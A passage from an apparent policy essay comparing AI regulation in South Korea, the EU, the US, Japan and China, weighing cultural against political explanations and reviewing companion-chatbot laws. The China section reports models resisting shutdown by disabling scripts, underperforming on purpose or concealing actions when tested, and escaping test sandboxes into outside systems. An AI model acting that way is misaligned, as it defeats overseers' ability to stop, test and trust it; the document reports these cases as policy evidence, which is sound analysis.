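South Korea modelled its law on the EU's, but with milder duties. Park, a law professor in Seoul, attributes the choice of the EU model mainly to the science ministry's ambitions. The ministry's AI branch grew out of a communications ministry that began as a postal agency and gradually extended its powers to internet providers and digital platforms. A single law for every industry would give the science ministry authority over AI when other ministries were competing for that authority.

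The ministry also needed support from civil society groups and progressive legislators. It had wanted the law to adopt a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later, but activists and the National Human Rights Commission objected, and the bill lapsed in 2024. Legislators removed the principle from the next version. They also replaced the term "high-risk AI" with "high-impact AI", a term Park traces to a Canadian bill that never became law.

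Companies pushed in the other direction. Naver, a South Korean company, has about 63 per cent of the country's search market and Google has about 30 per cent, while Kakao dominates messaging. Park believes the survival of these domestic companies was critical in allowing South Korea to depart from the European model. American technology companies sent detailed requests through their trade association. The South Korean government considered these requests carefully because it valued its alliance with the United States, wanted access to American technology and was wary of trade disputes.

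In 2021 Park advised the ministry against copying the EU, and he later helped draft proposals to change the law. He therefore describes the ministry's motives as a critic, although the lapsed bill and the objections to it are on the public record.

The main cultural factor in this account is what one Korean scholar calls "bashing culture". When a serious accident happens and no law exists to punish those responsible, the public and the media blame the government, so the ministry felt pressure to legislate quickly. This is a plausible cultural cause of a law, but it concerns what people expect from their government rather than what they think about machines.

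Other motives may have mattered too. Choi notes in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* that the law combined 19 bills and passed with overwhelming support from both main parties during a crisis over the president's declaration of martial law. Some of its many supporters may have had beliefs about AI that they never mentioned.

### Brussels and Washington

Europe and the United States share much of the Christian and philosophical tradition that Yam and colleagues use to explain Western unease about machines. But European and US general AI policies differ from each other even more than Japan's and South Korea's do.

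Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) compares the EU Act's four levels of risk with South Korea's simpler categories. The EU Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems. Limited-risk systems mostly have to meet transparency rules, and the rest are unregulated. The largest fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could have to pay $700 million, about 35,000 times the South Korean maximum.

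The Act takes effect in stages. 이 and 남 (2026) reported in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that its transparency duties and the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2026. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were also due to start then, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months.

The United States has relied on executive orders, voluntary standards, existing laws and the individual states. Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024 and later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Coloradans presumably see about as much mind in machines as other Americans do, so state politics probably explains their law better than cultural views of machines do.

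### Policy that changed while culture did not

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, and in July the White House published an action plan called *Winning the Race*. American religion, films and ideas about human uniqueness cannot have changed much in the 21 months between the order and the plan, but the presidency had passed to the Republicans, who had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order.

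Much of the argument since then has been about who may regulate AI. After the Senate rejected the ban on state laws, Trump signed another order in December 2025 directing the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework. Its six aims included protecting children, preventing censorship and enabling innovation.

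Japan changed course almost as quickly. In early 2024 its government signalled that it preferred strong AI regulation, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. By May 2025 it had a law that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* describes as "innovation-first". Shinto can't explain both the earlier preference for strong regulation and the law that followed.

Several governments with different cultures moved towards lighter regulation at around the same time. Canada's general AI bill expired in January 2025, and the EU proposed delaying some of its AI rules ten months later. Park links the EU's change to a 2024 report on its weak competitiveness and to American criticism of European rules at a summit in Paris. A shared fear of falling behind explains this shift better than any national tradition does.

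Culture could still limit how far policy swings. The United States has passed no general AI statute under Biden or Trump, and it has no general federal privacy law. The EU has both. A difference that lasts through several presidents and appears in two areas of technology probably has a lasting cause. That cause could be distrust of central government, which would count as culture, or the Senate's rules, under which most bills need 60 of 100 votes to advance.

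### What scales of culture can show

Some researchers have looked for a statistical link between culture and AI regulation. They often use scales developed by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, especially uncertainty avoidance, which measures how threatened people in a culture feel by ambiguous or unknown situations. One might expect countries that score high to want stricter rules for new technology.

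Wilczek and colleagues tested this with survey answers from 7,855 people in ten European countries. The countries' scores for uncertainty avoidance ranged from 23 in Denmark to 93 in Poland. The researchers controlled for age, gender, education, political views, internet use and type of media system. People in higher-scoring countries were more likely to worry that nobody would be responsible when AI went wrong, or that there would be nobody to complain to. People with either worry were more likely to want public intervention.

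Overall, though, people in higher-scoring countries were not significantly more likely to want public intervention. Without the controls, they were slightly less likely to want it (a correlation of −0.14). With the controls, they were significantly more likely to think that industry could deal with AI ethics on its own, the opposite of what one might expect.

The effective sample is also much smaller than ten countries. The countries fall into five media systems, with two in each, so controlling for media system effectively limits the analysis to comparing each country with its partner. The United Kingdom and Ireland have the same uncertainty avoidance score, so comparing them provides no information about its effect. The estimates therefore depend on four pairs: Germany and Austria, Denmark and Sweden, France and Italy, and Poland and the Czech Republic. Any other difference between Poland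 and the Czech Republic could look like an effect of culture.

The study measured what people wanted in 2019, not what their governments did. Nine of the ten countries are in the EU and now have the same AI Act, whether they score 23 or 93 on Hofstede's index. The United Kingdom has left the EU and prefers to regulate AI through its existing sector regulators. Ireland has the same score as the United Kingdom but is bound by the Act. Outside Europe, Japan scores 92 and has one of the lightest AI laws.

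Other studies suggest political systems may matter more than these scales. Howell (2025), in *WEIRD Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, describes an analysis of a 2023 survey in 31 countries, including Japan and South Korea. A higher level of democracy was the best predictor of low trust in AI. Kiss and Rosa-García (2025), in *Democracy and AI Acceptance*, used nationally representative surveys from 47 countries and found that democracy partly explains why people in emerging economies are more accepting of AI. Howell warns that wealth, education and democratic institutions developed together, so we cannot tell which caused the distrust.

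Laws may also change attitudes. AEI's *WEIRD Reactions to Privacy Regulation* reports that EU membership was associated with about 6 per cent more trust in the protection of personal data, after controlling for democracy. If the AI Act has a similar effect, a future survey could find that Europeans trust AI more, and someone could mistake this for a cultural trait that predated the law.

Adding more controls doesn't solve the problem when there are only a few dozen countries. If wealth, democracy and region together predict 80 per cent of the variation in a cultural score, only the remaining 20 per cent can help separate the effect of culture from theirs. A study of 30 countries would then be about as precise as a study of six in which culture was unrelated to the other factors. Studies of laws have even fewer cases, because the 27 EU members share one AI Act and effectively count as one.

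Cultural traits may also act in combination, and testing combinations requires even more countries. QUT's *The hidden driver of AI success* reports that half of Hofstede's dimensions mattered only in combination with others. The researchers found that culture was closely linked to a country's readiness to use AI, but only loosely to its national AI strategy. They suggest that governments often base these strategies on imitation, political cycles and international rankings. South Korea's borrowing from the EU fits that description.

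### Industry, ageing and existing law

Park divides countries by whether they regulate AI through a general law or sector by sector. Countries that have or are preparing a general law include South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil, Chile, Peru and the members of the EU. Those that regulate by sector or application include Japan, China, India, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Both groups contain Asian and Western countries, so whether a country is Eastern or Western predicts very little about its approach.

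Park describes the countries in the second group as leaders in AI development, which suggests that governments with a strong AI industry are reluctant to restrict it. This fits the United States well but Japan less well, since the Japanese government considers the country a laggard. Europe also worries about lagging behind, but it passed the strictest law. A weak industry can lead a government either to protect its citizens from foreign companies or to court investors, so industrial strength alone doesn't explain how strictly a government regulates AI.

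Ageing and labour shortages could make governments keener on automation. Japan and South Korea both have very low birth rates, which may help explain why both countries' AI laws promote the technology. But this can't explain why South Korea's law has penalties and Japan's doesn't. Germany and Italy are ageing too, and the EU Act binds both. Fear for jobs may matter more to public opinion. Wilczek and colleagues cite a study of Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China, which found that people may want their government to regulate AI when it makes employment uncertain.

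State capacity, a government's ability to carry out and enforce its policies, explains little here because all four governments could enforce a general AI law. Which part of the government is in charge matters more. In South Korea, a ministry with a history of regulating telecommunications wrote a law that protects the users of a service more than other people an AI system might affect. Japan put its prime minister in charge of a headquarters whose main task is to promote AI.

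Existing law explains Europe's approach better than culture does. Boine describes the AI Act as fundamentally a product safety law, and the EU had decades of experience with those. The EU also wanted to stop its members from dividing the common market with conflicting rules, a reason no single country has. In Japan, the Cabinet Office presents the AI law as an addition to existing laws, so those laws still limit what companies can do with AI, even though the AI law itself has no penalties.

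Competition between countries best explains the timing of recent changes. The American action plan's title refers to a race, and the Japanese Act includes international competitiveness and national security in its basic principles. But competition doesn't explain everything, since the EU and South Korea face it too and still have binding rules.

### What is left for culture

Culture may influence the wording and aims of laws more than their strictness. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts Western documents that present AI as a risk to people's rights with a Chinese plan that presents it as a national mission. But wording can also change with the government. The White House issued the AI Bill of Rights under Biden, and less than three years later, under the next administration, it issued *Winning the Race*, which also presents AI as a national mission.

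European language about rights has lasted longer. The 2020 white paper and the final AI Act both refer to fundamental rights, and the Act's ban on social scoring goes further than an ordinary product safety law. Ideas about dignity and privacy probably influenced which harms European legislators took most seriously. But South Korean activists made similar arguments about fundamental rights, so these ideas are not only European.

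These influences concern how people should treat one another and what they can expect from the state. There is much weaker evidence that beliefs about machine minds influence AI laws. The nearest example is the EU's rules on systemic risk. They stem partly from a belief that AI could become a powerful agent, but that belief came from AI researchers, not the general public.

Such beliefs could still have affected how officials in Tokyo or Seoul judged the risks, even if nobody wrote them into the law. Committee minutes and early drafts would be the best places to look. If legislators who talked about AI as a partner also voted for lighter legal duties, regardless of their party and the industries in their districts, that would be evidence that culture had influenced the law.

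## China's rules on loss of control and the cultural explanation of its doubts

In September 2026, several leaders of American AI companies called for frontier AI development to slow down. Lin (2026) writes in *China hat keine Zeit für KI-Panik* that the call met with indifference in China, where people regarded loss of control as a purely American problem and developers dismissed the alarm as hypocrisy.

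Two explanations for this reaction are easily confused. The cultural one is that people who find it natural for other things to have minds don't expect a clever machine to turn on them. The political one is that people trust the state to shut down any system that misbehaves. Someone who trusts the state this way may be sure that a machine could turn on people and still not worry about it. A government that sees no danger has no reason to write about it, but one that sees a manageable danger would be expected to write about both the danger and how to control it.

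### Three versions in two years

The most detailed Chinese texts on the subject are the three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. They come from Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes many of China's technical AI standards under the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260 released the first version in September 2024 to promote consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers, according to the edition of *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European standards project.

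According to version 1.0 of the framework, it cannot be ruled out that future AI will obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up competing with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes this as the first explicit loss-of-control scenario in a Chinese framework of this kind.

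The drafters treated self-awareness as part of how AI could come to struggle with humanity. This fits poorly with the cultural explanation, which predicts that Chinese writers will be relaxed about a machine with a mind. Zhao Tingyang had made a similar argument to the drafters' in 2019, though there is no evidence that they had him in mind.

Version 2.0 followed in September 2025. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning that AI might undergo sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then acquire resources, copy itself and become self-aware. TC260 also added a principle of trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explained that the principle was meant to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer,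 2025) reports that the drafters suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

By September 2026 the drafters had incidents to describe as well as scenarios. In the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), they write that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning that it helps to make itself more capable, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. A box in the main text summarises industry reports of three kinds of behaviour:

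- Some models, told to shut down, altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with their task.
- Some models that recognised a test performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done.
- Some models broke out of their test environment to get a better score and entered real outside systems.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour makes it harder to interrupt a model and to trust the results of safety tests. They had recent examples from both countries. In July, escaped OpenAI agents caused an intrusion that the model repository Hugging Face later investigated, and in August Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a British government test sandbox, according to The Straits Times.

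### An accident or a rival?

In version 3.0, TC260 lists deceiving testers and refusing instructions under "model safety", alongside made-up answers and hacked safeguards. The drafters describe the models' behavior rather than their motives, so a reader can take these risks seriously without believing that the models have minds. In the introduction to the risk categories, the drafters still mention that AI might escape human control, but they present this as a possible effect on society of a technology that imitates and extends human intelligence.

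Other Chinese writers also treat loss of control as something like an industrial accident. Weng (2025) is a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains Communist Party officials. In *从二阶防控到四阶规避*, Weng uses the image of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and recommends safety thresholds, planning for the worst case and spare capacity for errors. Engineers can fear a nuclear meltdown whatever they believe about spirits, because a reactor has no wishes.

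The vocabulary is also new. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, found no definition of loss of control for AI in Chinese literature. It therefore used the ordinary meaning of *shikong*, which covers both a thing that stops working as people intend and people who can no longer manage it. Even if the idea was imported, it reached official documents within only a few years, so Chinese culture can't have been much of a barrier to it. A defender of the cultural explanation could say that China had no definition because the fear was foreign, and that its experts imported the idea along with the technology, which may well be true of the wording.

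The drafters are also wary of machines that seem human. Version 2.0 includes a warning about emotional dependence on humanlike AI, which China also regulates separately. In version 3.0, they add that people may mistake what a humanlike robot is, or that the robot may manipulate them through their feelings. Someone who accepted the popular account that people in Eastern cultures are at ease with machine companions would not expect these warnings.

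### Which texts bind

None of the three frameworks is a law. The table shows how they fit with the other main statements on the subject.

| Text | Date | What it adds on loss of control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 | September 2024 | AI might copy itself, become self-aware and seek power | Guidance |
| Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | A sudden leap in intelligence; a principle of preventing loss of control | Guidance |
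| Guidelines on AI agents | May 2026 | Developers should be able to block and undo improper behaviour | Regulator's guidelines |
| Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai | July 2026 | AI should "always remain under human control" | Political direction |
| Framework 3.0 | September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement; models that resist shutdown and deceive testers | Guidance |

The internet regulator and other bodies jointly issued the guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software flaws, and leave the final decision on an agent's autonomous choices with its user. They are more specific than the frameworks, but they are not a statute.

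Guidance can have more force in China than the word suggests. In an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, calls version 3.0 a yardstick that regulators can hold companies to. TC260 can also turn guidance into standards. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into standards much faster than the United States.

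The main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content, according to Sheehan and Singer, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary aims. The rules have mostly not dealt with loss of control. China has also preferred to add clauses on AI to existing laws instead of passing a general AI law. The newsletter AI Safety in China describes one such revision as a policy signal that gave AI developers no new duties.

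However, China's lack of a binding law on loss of control is weak evidence that the country is unworried about it. The United States, where many of the loudest warnings come from, has no general federal AI law either.

### Deepfakes, hackers and factories

On 13 September 2026, the day before TC260 released version 3.0, a magazine tied to the internet regulator published an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen is responsible for both foreign espionage and political security at home. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, an analysis for an American think tank, Lee (2026) treats the essay as the clearest evidence of what worries the Chinese state.

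Chen identified six kinds of risk, starting with political security. He wrote that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fabrication about a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. Cyberthreats came second. He also named two American models, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) points out that the essay does not mention human extinction.

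Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more home-grown technology. He did not propose slowing down. But a security minister's job includes countering disinformation and foreign hackers, so the order of his list may reflect his ministry's duties as much as the government's priorities.

Such statements are harder to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Hengesbaugh's *Why runaway AI development does not serve China's interests* quotes Chen's call for a "comprehensive security barrier", which could mean protection against a model that doesn't follow instructions, a data leak or a threat to the Party. Counting mentions of *anquan* would therefore greatly overstate concern about loss of control.

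Other parts of the government mainly want to spread AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the "AI+" plan to use AI in manufacturing, science and the rest of the economy. It aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Officials hope AI will help with an ageing population and falling prices, and local governments have their own reasons to build computing centres and show results.

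In this plan, safety is largely a condition of success. CAICT, a state think tank, describes adoption in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) as a flywheel that needs a "safety core" to keep turning. Even in version 3.0, TC260 calls innovation the first priority. This fits Gal's earlier finding that Chinese policy leaned towards treating AI as a tool, although a tool can still be dangerous.

### Why one incident means different things in Washington and Beijing

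Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, offers an explanation that doesn't depend on beliefs about machine minds. Interviewed in *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), he says that Americans have long thought about AI in terms of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. When a model solves a famous problem or escapes a test, Americans ask whether AGI is close. He says Chinese leaders see AI as something that can improve many industries, and they judge each event without already having AGI in mind.

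A made-up example shows how much starting estimates can matter. One official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will escape control, and another thinks there is a 1 per cent chance. Both then hear of an incident that is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, the first official's estimate rises to 56 per cent and the second's to about 3 per cent. Both have reasoned equally well from the same evidence, but only the first is alarmed. After four such incidents, if they are independent, the estimates are 97 and 45 per cent, and both officials are worried.

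On this account, Chinese concern should grow as incidents accumulate, and official language has grown more alarmed since 2024. Sheehan's explanation does not account for the different starting points, and culture could be part of the reason for them. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction about life after AGI deeply shaped the people who build AI in the West, though he calls this a hot take. That would be a cultural explanation of Western expectations, but it does not depend on Chinese beliefs about spirits.

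Chinese companies may also be less different from American ones than they seem. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who admits to being an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers and expect to benefit from American work on alignment and security. Such companies can leave concerns about safety to their American rivals. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. If so, they share the doubts of many of the philosophers Song describes, and culture may be part of the reason.

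### If culture lowers the fear

If culture makes Chinese officials less afraid of machine minds, we should expect them to leave the subject out of their documents or describe such machines as companions. Their concern should also stay fairly steady, because culture changes slowly. When Chinese people explain their doubts, at least some should mention harmony with machines or say that humans have no special rank.

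The official texts fail the first two of these tests. In 2024 the drafters presented a self-aware AI as a competitor, and in 2026 they described models that resist shutdown. AI changed over those two years, while Chinese culture cannot have changed much.

People who doubt American warnings also mostly cite interests and timing. Zhou Zhou argues in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* (2026) that American companies and their opponents are fighting over who gets to define danger and write the rules. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that AGI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Companies have commercial reasons, too. Lee says a Chinese developer usually worries more about breaking rules on political content, which could endanger its business, than about a future capability threshold.

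China's response to warnings about AI seems to depend heavily on who gives them. In September 2026 China's foreign ministry dismissed an American executive's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering", while a committee under China's regulator was publishing a warning about recursive self-improvement. If cultural ease with machine minds explained the dismissal, Chinese officials should have discounted both warnings equally. Distrust of American companies explains the difference better, as does the fact that only the American warning included a request to slow down.

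The cultural explanation also has trouble accounting for Zeng Yi, who has written of a harmonious society of humans and AI but evidently still worries about AI. In spring 2026, he joined Xue Lan, another Chinese expert, at a discussion on Capitol Hill about AI risks that no country can manage alone, according to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

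The cultural explanation fits public attitudes better. Dong and colleagues found that China was among the countries with the least fear of AI in six jobs, and Lin's report of a shrug is consistent with this. Culture may help confine concern about loss of control to a small group of experts. But decades of economic growth, a government campaign for AI and limited public debate about its dangers could all produce the same pattern.

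### If officials are afraid but trust the state

If this reading is right, alarming scenarios and instruments of control should appear together, without any call to stop. Much of the record fits. Version 2.0 includes both the leap in intelligence and circuit breakers, and under the agent guidelines developers should detect, block and recover from bad behaviour. In his July speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", including monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants governments to coordinate on AI, collected such statements as grounds for hope, so it had a reason to choose encouraging ones. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) sums up the view of most Chinese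 policymakers as "powerful but governable".

The Party also has its own reason to fear AI that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer write that AI that escaped human control would escape the Party's control too. Lee asks whose control Xi means when he speaks of human control. A ruling party that tolerates no rival centre of power might therefore take loss of control more seriously than an elected government does, whatever its members believe about minds.

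It is harder to show that officials are confident. A list of safeguards shows what they plan, but officials who had doubts could have written the same list. TC260's own examples give them grounds for doubt, since a shutdown order achieves little if the model can disable the script that carries it out. The state could still cut the power to a data centre, but it could not recall every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies have released many of their best models in this form. Version 2.0 discusses the risks of such models at length but, according to Sheehan and Singer, its proposed technical remedy is little more than better assessment of how flaws spread.

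Trust in the state might itself be cultural, a shared expectation that the government can and should handle dangers. But like South Korea's "bashing culture", it would be a belief about government rather than about machines. Researchers could test this reading directly by asking Chinese officials and engineers how likely an AI is to resist control and how likely the state would be to stop it. Rating both as likely would support this reading.

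### If the texts are expert views with little force

A sceptic can argue that the frameworks show little more than what some specialists think. If so, warnings about loss of control will appear mainly in non-binding documents, senior leaders will stay vague or silent, and institutions with real power will focus on other things.

This was close to the truth for the first version. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more of a "declaration" of goals. Loss of control was only one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. According to Lee, Chinese experts on frontier risks have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. As late as May 2026, an analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen on the leaders' agenda but that they "haven't made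 up their mind" about it.

Some of the warnings may also be meant for foreign readers. TC260 published official English translations, and version 1.0's stated purpose was partly international. But Sheehan and Singer think version 2.0 was mainly for a domestic audience, because it fed into Chinese standards and TC260 released it at the country's annual cybersecurity week instead of at the United Nations the following week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that version 3.0 came out at the same annual event.

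The sceptical reading has become harder to defend since July 2026. Xi attended one of these conferences for the first time, and his speech there put loss of control on the whole bureaucracy's agenda. The preventing-loss-of-control principle in version 3.0 lists the same measures as the speech, in the same order: laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Whether the drafters copied Xi or both used existing official language, the principle is no longer just the opinion of a few specialists.

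In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that nobody in Chinese culture finds this prospect frightening.

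Companies have moved less clearly. Zhipu was the only Chinese firm among the original signatories of an international safety pledge in Seoul in 2024, though others later joined a domestic one. DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, noted a new safety department at ByteDance in October 2026. In December, Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that it was becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

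A mixture of the two political readings fits this record best. Chinese officials increasingly accept that AI could escape control, and they expect to manage the danger with monitoring and standards, without slowing adoption. Their binding rules still lag behind their warnings. The most useful sign to watch for is whether TC260 turns its passages on shutdown and deception into mandatory standards, as it did with labelling. A rule requiring developers to prove, before release, that a model can be switched off would take Chinese companies time and money, so it would be much better evidence of official fear than another warning.

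## Laws on human-like AI and on AI as a legal person

China's binding rules barely address loss of control, but since July 2026 they have covered AI that behaves like a companion. Some American states and the EU regulate such AI too. If beliefs about machine minds influence any policy, they should influence these laws, which deal with machines that seem to have minds. If the cultural explanation is right, rules should be light wherever people accept machines as companions. China's should then be especially lenient, since Chinese participants were more favourable to chatbots than American or Japanese participants in the study that Setionago reported.

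### China's rules on emotional dependence

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on human-like AI in December 2025 and issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of speaking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The draft had covered emotional interaction of any length. The final version also expressly excludes customer service, work assistants and teaching tools, unless they involve a continuing emotional relationship.

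Providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They may not pander to users in ways that make users dependent and damage their real relationships, and they may not aim to replace human contact. When a user wants to leave, the service must stop promptly, so a companion app could not beg its user to stay as the robot Nao did in the German experiment.

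If a user seems suicidal or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors are not allowed to have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for other companion services.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the risks behind the measures as emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (2026) similarly describes the draft as aimed at addiction and other psychological harms. The measures also have a political side, since the list of banned content starts with material that endangers national security. They do not address whether a machine can feel.

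The Chinese government also wants more of these products. The measures encourage companies to expand into childcare and companionship for the elderly. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, note that a 2017 state plan called for assistants capable of emotional interaction, and that the 2025 "AI+" plan promotes companion apps. China is lenient in that it allows adults, including pensioners, to have virtual girlfriends or friends, but it requires providers to watch these users for signs of dependence.

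### California and New York

New York's first law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. *Section 1700* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines a companion as a system that simulates a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (Public.Law, 2025) requires companies to tell users of any age, at the start and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. Section 1701 requires companies to try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services.

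In October 2025, California enacted *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which covers chatbots that can meet a user's "social needs". Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a suicide-prevention protocol. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to a legislative analysis, the bill is meant to address "emotional manipulation risks".

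In September 2026 California added Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*).

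New York then went further with *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in late October and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any chatbot that holds a continuing conversation, not only companions. It bans a dozen features for minors and for anyone whose age the company has not checked. A chatbot may not suggest to a child that it is human, alive or has human emotions, imply that they have a personal relationship, or flatter the child. It also may not bring up personal matters the child mentioned more than 12 hours earlier.

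One of the banned features is deceiving minors about a chatbot's "mechanical and non-sentient nature". Here legislators did write a belief about machine minds into binding law. Suppose a 16-year-old asks a chatbot whether it has feelings, and it answers that nobody knows. A court might consider that a violation, even though many philosophers would consider it an honest answer. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who says it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

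Hochul's stated reason was harm to children. *'As New York's mom Governor, I'm taking action'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that she cited "tragic incidents" and objected to chatbots that encourage self-harm or pose as a child's friend. She was also a week away from an election in which regulating technology companies was one of her main themes.

### Europe, Japan and South Korea

The EU has no separate law on AI companions. Under the AI Act, people must be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The stated concern is impersonation and deception. The Act also bans AI that distorts people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm, whether through manipulative techniques or by exploiting their age, disability or poverty. These bans have applied since February 2025. In a non-binding resolution in November 2025, the European Parliament called for a minimum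 age of 16 for using AI companions without a parent's consent.

| | China | California | New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Continuing emotional interaction | Chatbots that can meet social needs | Companions for all ages; most chatbots for minors | AI that interacts directly with people |
| Disclosure | Always | If users could be misled, and always to known minors | At the start and every three hours | Unless obvious |
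| Emotional dependence | Providers may not induce it at any age | Time limits for minors | No flattery or claimed relationships for minors | Only the general ban on harmful manipulation |
| Suicide risk | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact | Refer to crisis services; alert parents | Refer to crisis services | No specific duty |
| Extra rules for minors | No virtual partners or relatives | Age checks, or protections for everyone | Age checks and a dozen banned features | Ban on exploiting their age |

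The general AI laws in Japan and South Korea contain no special rules for AI companions either. South Korean companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Japan relies on voluntary guidelines, under which companies should not unfairly manipulate people's decisions or emotions. The cultural explanation predicts this lighter approach for Japan. But Japan's AI law imposes no penalties for any kind of AI, so its leniency towards companions needs no separate explanation.

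Regulators can also act without a special law, and two in very different cultures have used privacy law against companion chatbots. In 2021 South Korea's privacy regulator fined the maker of Iruda, a chatbot presented as a 20-year-old student, for misusing people's private messages. In 2025 Italy's privacy regulator fined the maker of Replika, an American companion app, €5 million.

### Similar harms, similar rules

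The cultural explanation is wrong about China, whose rules on emotional dependence protect adults as well as children, while the strictest American rules protect mainly children. A defender could reply that people who accept machines as companions use them more, so more of them come to harm and the government has to step in. That may be true, but acceptance would then predict both light rules and strict ones. The defender would also need evidence that Chinese people use AI companions more than Americans do. Gioino cites a survey by Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, in which 72 per cent of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

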